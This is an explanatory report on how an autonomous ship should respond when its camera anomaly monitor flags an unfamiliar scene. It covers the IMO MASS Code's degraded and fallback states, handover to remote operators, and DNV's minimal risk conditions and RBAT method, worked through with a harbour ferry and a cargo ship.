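# What an autonomous ship should do when its perception system meets a scene it does not recognise

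## What an unknown-scene alarm means and what the ship can do about it

An autonomous ship can carry out some of its functions, especially navigation, without a person directing each action. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for the safety of shipping, adopted its first code for such vessels, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The code's term, maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), covers everything from a crewed ship with a single function under software control to a ship with no one aboard and software keeping watch.

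When nobody is aboard, an operator usually stands by in a remote operations centre (ROC), a control room away from the ship from which they can run some or all of its functions. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reports that most such centres now assign one operator to each vessel, and that the hope is for one operator, or a small team, to eventually supervise many. An operator watching one ship has a fair chance of noticing something strange in the camera picture, but an operator watching ten needs software to alert them, which is the purpose of an unknown-scene alarm.

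### From the camera to the rudder

In a typical navigation system, cameras, radar and sometimes lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. One program separates water from everything else in the camera image to map where the ship could go. A second program, the object detector, draws boxes around things it can classify, such as a sailing boat or a buoy. A tracker then combines those boxes with radar echoes and data from AIS (the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, position and speed) to estimate where each object is heading.

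Collision avoidance comes next. In one common method, the software simulates a limited set of options, each a combination of course and speed, and scores each one by adding up the risk of collision, a penalty for breaking the traffic rules and the effort of the manoeuvre. The ship follows the option with the lowest score for a few moments, and then the software repeats the calculation with fresh data.

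All of this concerns where things are and how fast they move. Christensen and colleagues point out that the chain cannot interpret what a thing means. Their standard example is the diver-down flag, a small flag that marks people under the water nearby. Object detectors learn a short list of categories from labelled ship pictures, and rare things like this flag are often missing from the list. Suppose the detector labels the flag a buoy. The planner then plans a path that clears the buoy by a comfortable margin but takes the ship straight over the divers. No component has failed, so the error log would be empty.

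An anomaly monitor is software that warns when the sensor input differs from what engineers designed or trained the perception system for. It runs alongside the chain and performs none of its tasks. The version that Christensen and colleagues adapt from earlier robotics research uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network produces from images. Images with similar content get similar lists. The monitor stores the lists from ordinary past trips, measures how far the current one is from them, and raises the alarm if the distance exceeds a set limit. This comparison is fast enough to run continuously, so a slower and more computationally demanding analysis can wait until there is a reason for it.

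The technique is new at sea. "Maritime anomaly detection" has mostly meant spotting odd ship tracks in AIS data for shore-based traffic control, or detecting engine-room faults from vibration. Christensen and colleagues knew of no earlier work on anomalies in a ship's own camera view, and they describe their evidence that the monitor works in this setting as small.

### Unfamiliar things and dangerous things

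An unknown scene here means any view that sets off the monitor. The alarm means that the view is unfamiliar, which does not necessarily make it dangerous. Very different causes can push the same score over the threshold.

A diver flag signals people underwater, whom the ship could injure. A burning boat is a danger to the ship, so keeping a distance helps. A person in the water needs the ship to keep its propellers clear and may also need rescuing. An odd light, such as a low sun on a wet lens, may involve no strange object, but the detector could be missing ordinary boats in the glare. An inflatable flamingo blown off a beach requires only the usual avoidance of small floating objects.

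That list mixes two kinds of cause. The wet lens is a degraded sensor. It makes the picture worse, so every conclusion the software draws from it is less reliable. Researchers call the diver flag a semantic anomaly. The picture is sharp and the water map may be correct, but the meaning of one detail changes what the ship should do. Slowing down makes some sense in both cases, but a second sensor such as radar helps a good deal with glare and hardly at all with a flag.

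The alarm also doesn't show where the problem is. A monitor that scores the image as a whole produces a single number, with no bearing or distance, so the ship needs a further step to locate the problem before it can steer away from it.

The absence of an alarm also does not prove that the ship is safe. A car ferry crossing close ahead is a danger, but it is a very familiar sight in a harbour and should not trigger the monitor. Collision avoidance still has to handle dangers of this kind.

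### Two ships

The right response depends so heavily on the vessel that it helps to keep two invented ones in view throughout.

The first is a small ferry that carries passengers across a harbour at 5 knots (about 2.6 m per second, or 150 m per minute). It shares the water with kayaks, pleasure boats and the occasional swimmer, and relies mainly on cameras to detect them. Its thrusters can push in any direction, so it can stay over one spot without an anchor, which sailors call station-keeping.

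The second is a cargo ship 150 m long, making 12 knots in a traffic lane, a strip of sea where all through traffic goes the same way. It has radar and AIS as well as cameras. It has one propeller and a rudder, and no equipment for holding position in open water. At 12 knots it covers about 370 m a minute, or its own length every 24 seconds. Other ships follow it along the lane.

### The MASS Code and how far it reaches

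Most of the vocabulary for what happens after an alarm comes from the MASS Code, which is non-mandatory. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it as resolution MSC.595(111) at its 111th session, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. Member states can try the Code out while IMO prepares a binding version, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026).

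The Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. In practice that means ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). The Code does not cover high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service. Even for ships it covers, it applies only where the flag state's maritime authority judges that complying with the existing instruments is impracticable or insufficient.

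So the cargo ship in the example could come under the Code, but the ferry could not, because it carries passengers. IMO invites governments to apply the Code "as far as practicable" below 500 gross tonnage, but only to cargo ships. National authorities decide what the ferry must do. The Code's terms are still the clearest available, so this section uses them for both vessels.

IMO plans to develop a mandatory code in 2028, expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030, and has set its entry into force for 1 January 2032. Before that, governments will submit data on how the present text works in use, during an "experience-building phase". The Maritime Safety Committee will take up the framework for this phase at its next session, from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to the invitation, IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). U.S. Coast Guard officials expect the committee to finalise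 the framework there, while IMO speaks only of re-establishing a working group to develop it. Shipping Australia's *IMO's autonomous ship code experience building phase* calls for something like a stress test, on the grounds that nobody has yet tried the Code's provisions in real operation. The definitions below are clear on paper but also untested, because no body of cases yet exists to show how authorities will read them.

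### Degraded, fallback, unsafe

The operational design domain (ODD) describes the limits of a single system or function, such as camera perception. IMO defines it as the design range in which the system can operate as intended, a range that includes internal events, such as a failed component, and external conditions, such as weather and geography. The operational envelope (OE) describes what the whole ship can and cannot do. It covers the ODDs of all relevant systems, the area of operation, the traffic, and the division of work between people and software.

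The remaining terms describe what happens when something crosses a limit.

| Term | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Degraded state | A function has left its ODD, but the ship as a whole can still operate within its OE |
| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its OE and enters a state that its designers defined in advance |
| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its OE without having reached a fallback state, or is exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident |
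| Contingency plan | The ship has gone beyond what a predefined fallback state covers, and emergency procedures begin |

The boundary between the first two rows carries most of the weight. IMO states that one function leaving its ODD "should not necessarily" take the ship out of its OE, and that designers should write the OE to include all reasonably foreseeable degraded states. A ship in a degraded state therefore still counts as being in normal operation, odd as that sounds. (The text is not perfectly consistent. In the chapter on system design, "fallback state" appears as a gloss on continuing to operate at reduced performance, which is closer to what the definitions call degraded.)

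Suppose the cargo ship is sailing on a clear afternoon when low sun behind drifting haze turns the sea and sky orange, and the anomaly monitor goes off. Camera perception has left its ODD. However, the ship's approved documents permit it to continue in daylight on radar and AIS alone if both work and no more than eight other ships are within six nautical miles. Both work, and five ships are within that range. The ship is therefore in a degraded state, but it does not have to enter a fallback state. The operator should still get an alert, because a system critical to the ship's operation has exceeded its ODD.

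If the radar then fails, the ship can no longer stay within its OE and should enter one of its fallback states, perhaps a slow speed on a heading clear of the lane. If it cannot reach a fallback state because the steering has also failed, it is in an unsafe state and the contingency plan takes over. That plan might involve tugs and warnings to nearby traffic.

The same alarm could send the ferry directly to a fallback state, such as holding position, if cameras are its only reliable means of detecting a swimmer. Losing them would take the whole vessel outside its envelope.

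Suppose the orange haze in the cargo ship's case was smoke from a burning tanker three miles ahead. Radar would show the tanker as one more echo, traffic would still be under the limit, and the ship would still be in a merely degraded state by its own documents. Terms such as "degraded" classify only the condition of the ship, but in an unknown scene the uncertainty is about what is around it.

Unknown scenes also fit awkwardly with the idea of an ODD. IMO asks that a system be able to detect whether it is operating within its ODD, and gives examples of measurable limits, such as maximum wind speed and wave height. An unrecognised diver flag on a calm, bright day breaches none of them. Christensen and colleagues note that when software learns from examples, the conditions it can handle are implicit in the training data, and nobody can list their limits. They treat the monitor's alarm as a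 sign that a function is leaving its ODD. This report adopts that sensible reading, but the alarm is only a proxy for a boundary that is not written down anywhere.

The Code also does not specify how a ship should respond to an unknown scene. IMO's listed fallback triggers include a lost or compromised communication link and a fire in a compartment tied to the control of the ship, but not an unfamiliar camera view. The record that accompanies a ship's safety certificate has a table for listing each fallback state, the conditions for entering it and the response to it. Designers choose whether to include an anomaly alarm in that table, and beside which response, and the maritime authority approves their choice long before the ship meets an unfamiliar scene.

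Another term often used in this field is minimal risk condition (MRC), sometimes "minimum risk condition". It comes from road-vehicle standards, where it means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Writers on autonomous ships use it more loosely, for a state chosen to keep risk tolerable when normal operation cannot go on. That is close to a fallback state, and IMO likewise asks that being in one "should not result in an intolerable risk". However, the term MRC implies that the risk is low, while a fallback state is named for the circumstances in which the ship enters it, and designers have to demonstrate that the risk is low. The term MRC also carries over from road vehicles the assumption that stopping is safe, but a ship with its engine stopped drifts, unlike a parked car.

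### The possible responses

Other vessels have to make sense of what the ship does, and a sudden stop intended as caution can confuse the ship behind. They interpret her actions through COLREG, the 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, which sets out how ships must behave when they meet and which lights, shapes and sound signals show what a ship is doing. In many encounters between two power-driven vessels, one is the give-way vessel, which must keep clear, and the other is the stand-on vessel, which must at first keep her course and speed so that the give-way vessel can plan around her. A vessel that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of exceptional circumstances is classed as "not under command". COLREG applies to both the ferry and the cargo ship, and IMO asks a MASS to comply with it and grants it no privilege over conventional ships.

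Six responses are open to a ship after an alarm, though not every ship can carry out all of them.

| Response | What the ship does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with caution | Keeps roughly to its course and speed while the operator and the other sensors check the scene | Other sensors that can detect the danger, if there is one |
| Slow down | Reduces speed to gain time and shorten its stopping distance | Enough steering at the lower speed |
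| Alter course | Turns away from the strange area or passes around it | Free water, and some idea of where the strange thing is |
| Hold position | Stops and stays over one spot with thrusters and propellers | Suitable thrusters, power, a position fix, moderate wind and current |
| Anchor | Stops and drops anchor | Suitable depth and seabed, and an anchor that works without crew |
| Hand over | Calls on a person to take control | A working link and an operator who is free and has time to understand the scene |

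A ship's response will usually combine several rows. The ferry might slow down, stop and hold position within half a minute, calling the operator as it does so. For the cargo ship, anchoring in the middle of a traffic lane is close to the worst option, but it may be reasonable after a slow turn out of the lane. IMO asks that anchoring equipment on a MASS be able to work remotely or autonomously during fallback states, so anchoring is a real option even with no crew aboard.

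Handing over determines who decides, whereas the other five responses are movements, so the ship still has to do something in the meantime. The takeover time runs from the alarm until a person understands the situation and has effective control. The fallback manoeuvre is what the ship does in that interval, whether it makes a short movement or holds position. Christensen and colleagues place this manoeuvre inside the fallback state and restrict it to brief actions that are approved in advance and that the operator can override at any moment. A ship in a merely degraded state may need one just as much. If a person needs one minute to take over, the ferry at full speed travels 150 m in that time, and the cargo ship travels 370 m into the scene that set off the alarm.

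## The case for handing over to a person

Before a ship can respond well to a strange scene, someone has to work out what the scene means. On one view, that has to be a person, and the software's job is to raise the alarm and keep the ship safe until somebody takes over.

The software's reading of a scene deserves the least trust when the scene is unfamiliar to the perception system. A person can draw on knowledge from outside the training data. A ship's officer who has never seen a diver flag tied to a blue buoy may still recognise it, or may radio the harbour office and ask. Christensen and colleagues write that interpreting such scenes has traditionally relied on human judgement because they are ambiguous, varied or rare in the data.

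IMO defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings, comprehending their meaning and projecting what will happen next, and asks an autonomous navigation system to maintain enough of it for safe navigation. Navigation software does the first and third of these, but it can miss the meaning, as with the diver flag, and a person would have to supply that.

A remote operator has limitations too. If low sun on a wet camera lens set off the alarm, the operator has to look through that lens as well. They may also have just been attending to another ship. So the case for a handover depends on how much the operator can see and how much time they have.

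### What the MASS Code asks for

The adopted MASS Code is the fullest statement of this view. IMO reasons that because operating a ship "without any human interaction has limitations", operators should always be able and prepared to take over. These provisions matter most after an alarm. Because the Code is voluntary, each is a recommendation, worded with "should".

| Paragraph | Provision |
|---|---|
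| 8.7.3 | A human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene |
| 8.7.4 | Operators get "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation and take control |
| 8.4.2 | Designers define in advance how the ship enters and leaves each fallback state, in a form that they can test |
| 8.4.4 | Where the risk assessment calls for it, the ship has more than one independent fallback state available at any time |
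| 8.4.5 | The ship can notify crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state and while it remains in one |
| 13.4.1 | Operators get an alert when a critical system leaves its ODD or is about to |
| 16.4.1 | The navigation system cannot use or change the voyage plan without the master's approval |
| 16.5 | An operator can override the navigation system by simple, independent means and take control immediately |
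| 17.2.9 | The ship has measures ready for a lost or weak connection, including a fallback state when necessary |

DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary of the meeting that adopted the Code, lists the responsible human master among the key features. (DNV is a classification society, one of the bodies that set technical standards for ships and survey them.) Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any time. The master may work from the ROC unless there are people on board, in which case IMO wants the master there too. The Code does not cover the harbour ferry, but an authority that borrowed its principles would have to put a master aboard or drop that requirement.

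The word "independent" in paragraph 8.4.4 also affects the choice of fallback states. IMO asks designers to consider foreseeable events that disturb several systems at once, and to guard against them mainly with independent layers of protection. A heavy squall, for instance, can blur the camera, clutter the radar and weaken the satellite link within the same minute. Suppose the cargo ship has two fallback states, holding a slow, steady course and leaving the lane under power. A single engine failure would remove both, so anchoring, where the depth allows it, would be a more independent alternative.

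A handover also requires a communications link. IMO asks that the link keep its full capacity after any single failure, and that machinery tolerate losing the link altogether. Even a ship designed to rely on human judgement must therefore be able to stay safe for a while without human help.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that the duty of human oversight seems to contradict the Code's definition of "autonomous", and doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist under the Code. She worked from a draft because the final text was not yet public. The draft definition described equipment "controlled by automation without human assistance", in the version that Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, the association of classification societies, annexed to their *Comments for consideration in the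 finalization of the MASS Code* (2026). By the narrower definition that was adopted, equipment is autonomous if it can, under specified conditions, determine control actions without human intervention. Software can do that while a person retains the power to overrule it, so the final wording removes much of the contradiction. Friedman's practical point still holds, since a company that must keep an operator ready at all times saves less on operators than one might expect from the word "autonomous".

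### One handover, step by step

Suppose the cargo ship is travelling in its traffic lane at 12 knots with no one aboard. The camera picks up a pale, rounded shape low in the water 1.5 nautical miles ahead, which the ship will reach in seven and a half minutes. The shape is the hull of a capsized yacht, and the object detector has no category for it.

When the monitor's score crosses its limit, the ROC receives an alert. Under IMO's provisions, the alert should appear for handling at the station of the operator in charge of the task, and the master should receive it too. Meanwhile the ship begins its fallback manoeuvre, perhaps slowing to 6 knots while keeping to the lane. If it then enters a fallback state, it has to notify the operator of that as well. But IMO wants no more than one alert per situation where practicable, so a sensible system would update the first alert instead of sounding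 a second. Too many alarms are a familiar hazard on ships. DNV reports that the same IMO meeting endorsed work on alert standards for engine control rooms, to keep operators from being overwhelmed in critical situations.

The operator now needs to understand the alert, which IMO says should contain enough information to show the consequences of the situation and help the operator decide what to do. To study what operators need, Christensen and colleagues ran five handover sessions with a real vessel and a diver flag, triggering the alert manually and asking operators to think aloud. Operators needed a permanent, explicit display of who was in control. They lost time switching between the map and the camera, and asked for the camera picture to show the hazard's distance and bearing, the recommended corridor and the ship's own path. They preferred short phrases to dense text, and the researchers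 concluded that showing when the system last detected the hazard would have saved them some searching. These findings can suggest a design, but five sessions with one scenario are too few to validate it.

The next step is acceptance, which requires the operator to learn what the ship is doing, where the traffic is and what the pale shape might be. Acknowledging the alert shows only that somebody has noticed it. An operator with four other ships on their screens needs to pass those ships' alerts to a colleague, and IMO asks that the equipment allow this. If command passes to a different master at the same time, the new master should have time to become familiar with the situation before taking responsibility, and the old one remains responsible until then.

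Then control changes hands. IMO asks for no loss of control during the transfer, no possibility of exercising control from two places at once, and a clear indication both on board and ashore of where control lies. Christensen and colleagues used a gradual method on their test vessel, in which the thrusters receive a weighted sum of two commands:

thrust = (1 − α) × software command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator command

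The factor α rises from 0 to 1 over a set phase-in period. At the start the operator's joystick command already counts at half strength, and by the end the software has no effect. If the signal drops partway through, the vessel reverts to automatic steering. If the software pushes forward and the operator pulls back equally hard, the vessel still has half the forward thrust at α = 0. The two commands cancel at α = 1/3, and the thrust reverses after that. An operator who pulls harder reverses the thrust sooner, which is easy at low speed, and this vessel was moving at only one knot. It is arguable whether such a blend satisfies IMO's request that an operator be able to take control "immediately", because the operator influences the thrust at once but has full control only at the end of the phase-in. Designers of large ships would do well to offer an instant cut-off too.

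The operator recognises the hull once the camera is zoomed in, and steers wide of it. There may be people in the water, so the ship may need to attempt a rescue, and IMO wants it to have a plan that lets the master assist. Afterwards, the operator brings the ship back to its route and returns the steering to the software. If the ship needs a different route because of the delay, the master approves the new voyage plan first. The ship's records of these events, including the automated decisions, should survive for at least 30 days.

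### Whether the ship may alter course by itself

In this example the ship slowed but did not turn until someone had control. Under the approval rule, the navigation system cannot modify the voyage plan without the master's approval. This can easily be read as requiring the ship to hold her course towards the unknown object until the master answers.

The rest of the navigation chapter suggests that the ship need not always wait for approval. The approval rule belongs to voyage planning, which IMO treats as a separate sub-function of navigation. Under collision and grounding avoidance (paragraph 16.4.3), the system should ensure a means of acting in accordance with COLREG, and decisions to alter course or speed should be timely. A turn that had to wait for the master's approval would often come too late. Under route execution (16.4.4), the ship follows the planned route "within the predefined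 limits of allowable deviation" and alerts the master if circumstances make it necessary to deviate from the plan, but IMO does not ask it to wait for a reply.

The voyage plan is best understood as the intended route together with its margins. Suppose the master has approved a route with a margin of 500 m on either side. If the ship moves 300 m to starboard to pass a capsized yacht, it is still following the approved plan. Turning out of the lane to anchor exceeds the margin, but if the designers listed that move as a fallback response, the maritime authority has already accepted it, and the ship can alert the master while turning. Working out a new route to another port changes the plan and needs approval first.

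IMO's avoidance provisions concern collisions between vessels, contact with fixed objects and groundings, so they do not easily cover some unrecognised scenes, such as divers beneath a flag. A ship turning to avoid the divers would have to stay within the margins of its route or use a fallback response that the authority has approved. Designers who want a ship to steer clear of things it does not recognise should therefore provide for this in advance, in either the route margins or the fallback response. Christensen and colleagues take a similar view, based on the 2024 draft. They read the approval rule as a ban on editing the overall plan, which still allows their fallback manoeuvre to move the vessel.

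### Whether a person must end every fallback

Christensen and colleagues also write that the Code makes a handover to a human necessary and excludes "fully autonomous recovery behaviors", but the adopted text does not support so general a claim. IMO defines a fallback response as the actions and procedures to enter a fallback state, stay safely within it and "eventually recover from" it. Under paragraph 8.4.3, the response should avoid harm while the ship returns to her OE and to normal operation, but the paragraph does not specify who brings her back. The Code's general term for whoever performs or supervises a control action is "agent", which can be a human or software. Even for emergencies, IMO asks only that the master and dedicated operators be *able* to take control until the emergency is over.

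In the design that Christensen and colleagues tested, the manoeuvre ends when the operator overrides it or when the alert clears. An alert can clear without anyone touching the controls, so this design does not always need a person to end the manoeuvre either. Their claim makes more sense if "recovery" means only picking a safe alternative goal and carrying on without help, as the robots they contrast with ships do. A ship that decided to end her trip at a different quay would indeed be subject to the approval rule.

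The adopted Code therefore allows automatic recovery, under a master who remains responsible and an operator who can step in, but automatic recovery is not necessarily wise after an unknown scene. If sunset glare set off the alarm, the software can reasonably resume once the sun has gone and the monitor has been quiet for some minutes. But if a diver flag set it off, the monitor may go quiet because the ship has turned and the flag is out of the camera's view, while the divers are still there. Automatic recovery is easy to defend when the ship can measure the cause, such as a lost connection that has come back. When nobody has explained the alarm, designers should require a person to end the fallback, even though IMO does not.

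### "Ample time" without a number

The Code does not specify how long a takeover may take or what the ship should do in the meantime. A company could describe its operator's time as ample in every document and still have an operator who arrives too late. Christensen and colleagues cite estimates of takeover time from about twenty seconds to several minutes, so what counts as ample could vary widely.

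The usual reply is that this is how a goal-based code works. IMO sets goals and functional requirements, and the company seeking approval has to show, through a risk assessment of the particular ship, how it meets them. Some arithmetic shows why a single figure would fit badly. Let *d* be the distance to a stationary unknown object, *r* the distance the ship must keep in reserve for turning or stopping, and *T* the takeover time. The operator has control in time only if the ship's average speed during the takeover is at most (*d* − *r*) / *T*.

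If a kayak-sized object is 60 m ahead of the ferry, the reserve is 15 m and the operator needs 60 seconds, the ferry must average no more than 0.75 m per second, about 1.5 knots. A minute is too long at full speed, so the ferry has to slow down sharply at once. If the yacht is 1.5 nautical miles (2,780 m) ahead of the cargo ship, the reserve is 1,000 m and the operator needs three minutes, the limit is almost 10 m per second, or 19 knots. The cargo ship is making only 12 knots, so three minutes is ample. Whether there is enough time to hand over therefore depends on distance, speed and the fallback manoeuvre as well as on the operator.

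IMO gives the authority some means of checking such a calculation. The company's summary of who does what should let it evaluate the operators' workload. The company's test plan should consider unexpected inputs and fallback states, and simulation should not replace full-scale trials. If an ROC approved for one ship takes on a second, the assumptions behind the approval may need review, because a comfortable takeover time is most likely to shrink then.

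This answers the complaint about time better than the one about manoeuvres. A trial can confirm that the ship slows when the monitor goes off and that an operator takes over within three minutes, but it can cover only the few strange scenes that the testers thought of. Different authorities may also accept very different times as ample, and experience may not settle the matter soon. DNV notes that IMO can adopt the mandatory code without first completing the experience-building phase.

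IMO asks that a fallback response avoid harm to human life, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. Classification societies give more detail in their guidance on minimal risk conditions. But a manoeuvre that avoids harm beside a burning boat may injure divers under the ship, and the ship has to begin its response before the person who could tell the two situations apart has taken over.

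## The case for slowing, stopping and holding position

The ship has to respond before anyone has identified what caused the alarm, so there is a good argument for choosing in advance one response that is tolerable for most causes. Slowing down, then stopping if the alarm persists, is the obvious candidate because the ship can do it without interpreting the scene.

The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so if the cargo ship slows from 12 knots to 6 before it hits something stationary, it hits with a quarter of the energy. It also takes twice as long to reach the object at the lower speed, which gives the operator more time. Slowing helps less when most of the closing speed comes from the other craft. If a speedboat heads straight for the ferry at 20 knots while the ferry makes 5, they close at 25 knots. Stopping the ferry reduces that to 20 knots, which cuts the energy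 by only about a third.

Slowing is also easier to undo than a turn. If the strange object turns out to be an inflatable toy, the ferry speeds up again and arrives a minute late, whereas a ship that has turned the wrong way may not have time to turn back.

A fixed response is also easier to approve. If the ship slows down and holds position in every unknown scene, engineers don't have to predict all the strange things it will meet. They can list the winds, currents and loads in which it must stop, and test the response in all of them. Stopping therefore fits IMO's request for a testable fallback response well. IMO also asks that the response not increase the threat to people and other ships, which is harder to show because it depends on what is nearby.

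### Minimal risk conditions in DNV's guidance

Much of the thinking about safe states for autonomous ships comes from DNV. The organisation, then called DNV GL, issued a guideline on the subject in 2018 and a revised edition, *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (DNV-CG-0264), in 2021. DNV considers the field too immature for detailed rules on every design, so it offers a process for assessing risk, with technical guidance where possible. In January 2025 it added a family of class notations, which are labels for ships that meet a particular set of its rules, according to The Mover's *DNV launches class notations for autonomous shipping* (2025). Ocean News' *DNV Launches Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships Class Notations* reports that the notations build on the guideline and cover remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy.

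The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned DNV GL to apply the 2018 guideline in a study called SAFEMASS. The first part, *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and colleagues, 2020), describes three ships: a car ferry on a Norwegian fjord, a container ship between Germany and Norway, and a bulk carrier sailing from Rotterdam to Milne Inlet in Arctic Canada. All three had qualified operators aboard, but their bridges could be empty for long periods. In September 2019 a team of industry experts spent two days identifying what could go wrong, and the researchers used the results to build fault trees for collision and capsize. The researchers had too little data to calculate any risks.

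They define an MRC as a state the ship should enter when it meets a situation that is outside normal operation but that its designers still expect it to handle at acceptable risk. Their ten examples include moving as slowly as possible, limping to a safe place, keeping position, dropping an emergency anchor and beaching the ship under control. Designers rank the options separately for each kind of event, so the list's numbering is not a ranking. If the ship cannot enter the first-ranked condition, or that condition fails, it moves to the second.

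Each sequence ends in a "last resort", a state with no further fallback. Designers should not normally accept a last resort that the ship cannot sustain indefinitely. Øie and colleagues expect a ship in congested water to have at least two MRCs available at any time. Øie (2020), in the summary volume of the same title, asks for at least one everywhere, including when an operator fails to respond within a set time. IMO, by contrast, does not rank fallback states.

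Øie also recommends keeping the system that takes a ship into an MRC separate from its main navigation system. This favours simple responses, because a separate controller that only slows the ship and holds it still can be small, while one that picked a path through traffic would need its own version of most of the navigation software.

The guideline comes closest to addressing an unknown scene in its advice on lost functions. A ship that loses its collision avoidance can compensate by keeping position, since a stationary ship does not run into anything, although other vessels can still run into it.

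However, events that designers expect more than once a year, such as common equipment failures, should not force a ship into an MRC. The design should let the ship carry on or deal with the problem more mildly. Øie and colleagues had breakdowns in mind, but the same reasoning applies to unknown scenes. A harbour ferry will surely meet more than one unfamiliar sight a year, so on this principle its first response should be mild, such as slowing down while an operator looks. It should come to a full stop only if the alarm persists or the object is close.

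A stop can also cause more disruption when each operator supervises more ships. In the second part of the study, DNV GL considered three identical ships with nobody aboard, supervised by one bridge operator and one engine operator ashore. While the bridge operator deals with an emergency on one ship, nobody may be watching the other two. DNV GL therefore suggests that a critical event on one ship should automatically send the others into an MRC, and that the control centre might have an emergency stop button for the whole fleet. This protects the unwatched ships, but if designers counted an unknown scene as a critical event, one ship meeting such a scene could stop all three, wherever the others were.

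Under the 2018 definition, an MRC had an acceptable level of risk. By 2022 DNV was describing it as a temporary state that is "as-safe-as-possible", which is a weaker guarantee. *RBAT Part 3* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) replaces the term with "fallback state" and defines it much as the MASS Code does, without guaranteeing any level of risk. This definition is better for unknown scenes, where the ship may be unable to tell whether its new state is safe.

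### Four ways to slow or stop

A ship that slows down has to keep enough speed to steer reliably, because its rudder works by deflecting the water that flows past it. Designers of a ship like the example cargo ship have to set that minimum speed. Besides its engine and steering gear, the ship needs measurements of its heading and speed, neither of which requires a camera. It still has to avoid obstacles while it moves, and if the cameras have failed, it has to rely on radar and AIS. These can detect a ferry, but a swimmer carries no AIS and may not show up on radar.

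In station-keeping, the ship stops, and software repeatedly compares its actual position with the intended one and uses the thrusters to correct the difference. This requires thrusters, power, a compass heading and a position fix, usually from satellites. It works in complete darkness or glare because it does not require seeing anything.

Øie and colleagues assumed that all three of their ships could hold position. Their ferry has thrusters that can turn to push in any direction. The two cargo ships have an ordinary propeller and rudder plus a bow thruster, and stay in place by pointing into the wind or current and adjusting the power. The researchers warn against confusing this with dynamic positioning, the more capable kind of station-keeping common in the offshore industry. The assumption that a ship can hold position is generous, and the example cargo ship does not meet it.

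**Drifting** means stopping the propellers and letting the wind and current carry the ship. It needs no equipment or information, so almost no failure can prevent it. It is also the only one of the four options that reliably keeps the propellers still from the start, which matters a great deal if there are people in the water. But nobody controls where the ship goes. SAFEMASS does not include drifting among its ten examples, and close to shore it would fail the test for a last resort because the ship could not drift indefinitely.

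Anchoring is a better last resort than station-keeping on limited fuel or battery charge, because once the anchor holds, the ship can stay put without engine power. It requires an anchor that works without crew, a depth reading, and a chart that shows the seabed and any cables or pipelines on it, none of which depends on a camera. But an anchor dropped beside an unrecognised diver flag could land on a diver, and raising the anchor takes far longer than speeding up again after a pause.

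### Testing a fallback with RBAT

EMSA also commissioned DNV to develop the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), a method for checking whether responses like these are good enough. IMO lists it in the MASS Code among the methods a company can refer to. An analyst first describes what the ship does and which person or program does it. They then identify ways this could become unsafe, rank the worst outcome if nothing intervenes, and look for measures that would prevent that outcome.

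Some measures are built into the function that failed, such as switching from a broken sensor to a spare. Others, including fallback states, come from outside it. An outside measure counts only if it is unaffected by the event that caused the problem and by other measures already in use. The analyst rates the measures' combined effectiveness on a scale from "low" to "extremely high". The risk level depends on this rating, how bad the outcome would be, and how often the ship is exposed to the conditions that make it possible.

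Kvinnesland and colleagues consider it a strength that RBAT does not need estimates of how often things fail. That suits unknown scenes, for which nobody has such figures. The analyst still has to judge exposure, such as how often divers are near the route.

DNV's *Testing of RBAT on specific cases of MASS concepts* (2022) includes the case of a hypothetical 80 m battery-powered container vessel that crosses the Oslofjord between Horten and Moss in about 35 minutes at 10 knots. The ship has no one aboard, and a control centre ashore supervises it over the mobile phone network. If the connection fails, the ship is to hold position until the connection returns, while alerting other ships with AIS and light signals and notifying the local traffic service. DNV classes this state as an MRC.

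The table applies the main steps of RBAT to that response, first for a lost connection and then for an unrecognised diver flag. DNV specifies the lost connection and the response to it. The other entries are illustrative.

| Step | Lost connection | Unrecognised diver flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe condition | The ship sails on with nobody able to supervise it | The ship sails on towards divers |
| What makes an accident possible | Other traffic, including a busy car ferry on the same route | Divers at or near the surface |
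| Worst outcome if nothing intervenes | A collision with the car ferry | A propeller kills a diver |
| Built-in recovery | Switching to a second phone network, if the ship has one | None, because no component is faulty |
| Outside measure | Hold position | Hold position |
| Does the original event disable the measure? | No | No |
| Does the measure prevent the outcome? | Probably, if other traffic keeps clear | Only if the ship stops short of the divers |

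Holding position works well when the ship loses its connection, because the thrusters run on the ship's own batteries and need no signal from shore. The ship has two thrusters at the bow and two at the stern. Each pair is split between separate switchboards, so one electrical failure should leave a working thruster at each end.

Holding position works less well as a last resort because the ship cannot do it indefinitely. Its batteries hold enough charge for a return trip plus an allowance for contingencies. The next step would be to go to an anchorage or a quay. DNV lists three safe harbours near the route, all with good conditions for anchoring and depths between 8 and 40 m. Anchoring is much less likely to work in the middle of the fjord, where the water is up to about 200 m deep. The ship therefore has to leave for a harbour while it still has enough charge to get there.

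In the diver flag case, holding position also passes the independence test, because an unfamiliar flag does not affect the thrusters, compass or satellite receiver. But the ship holds position by running its thrusters, which can injure a diver even when they work perfectly. An analyst who checked only whether the ship could still hold position would miss this danger.

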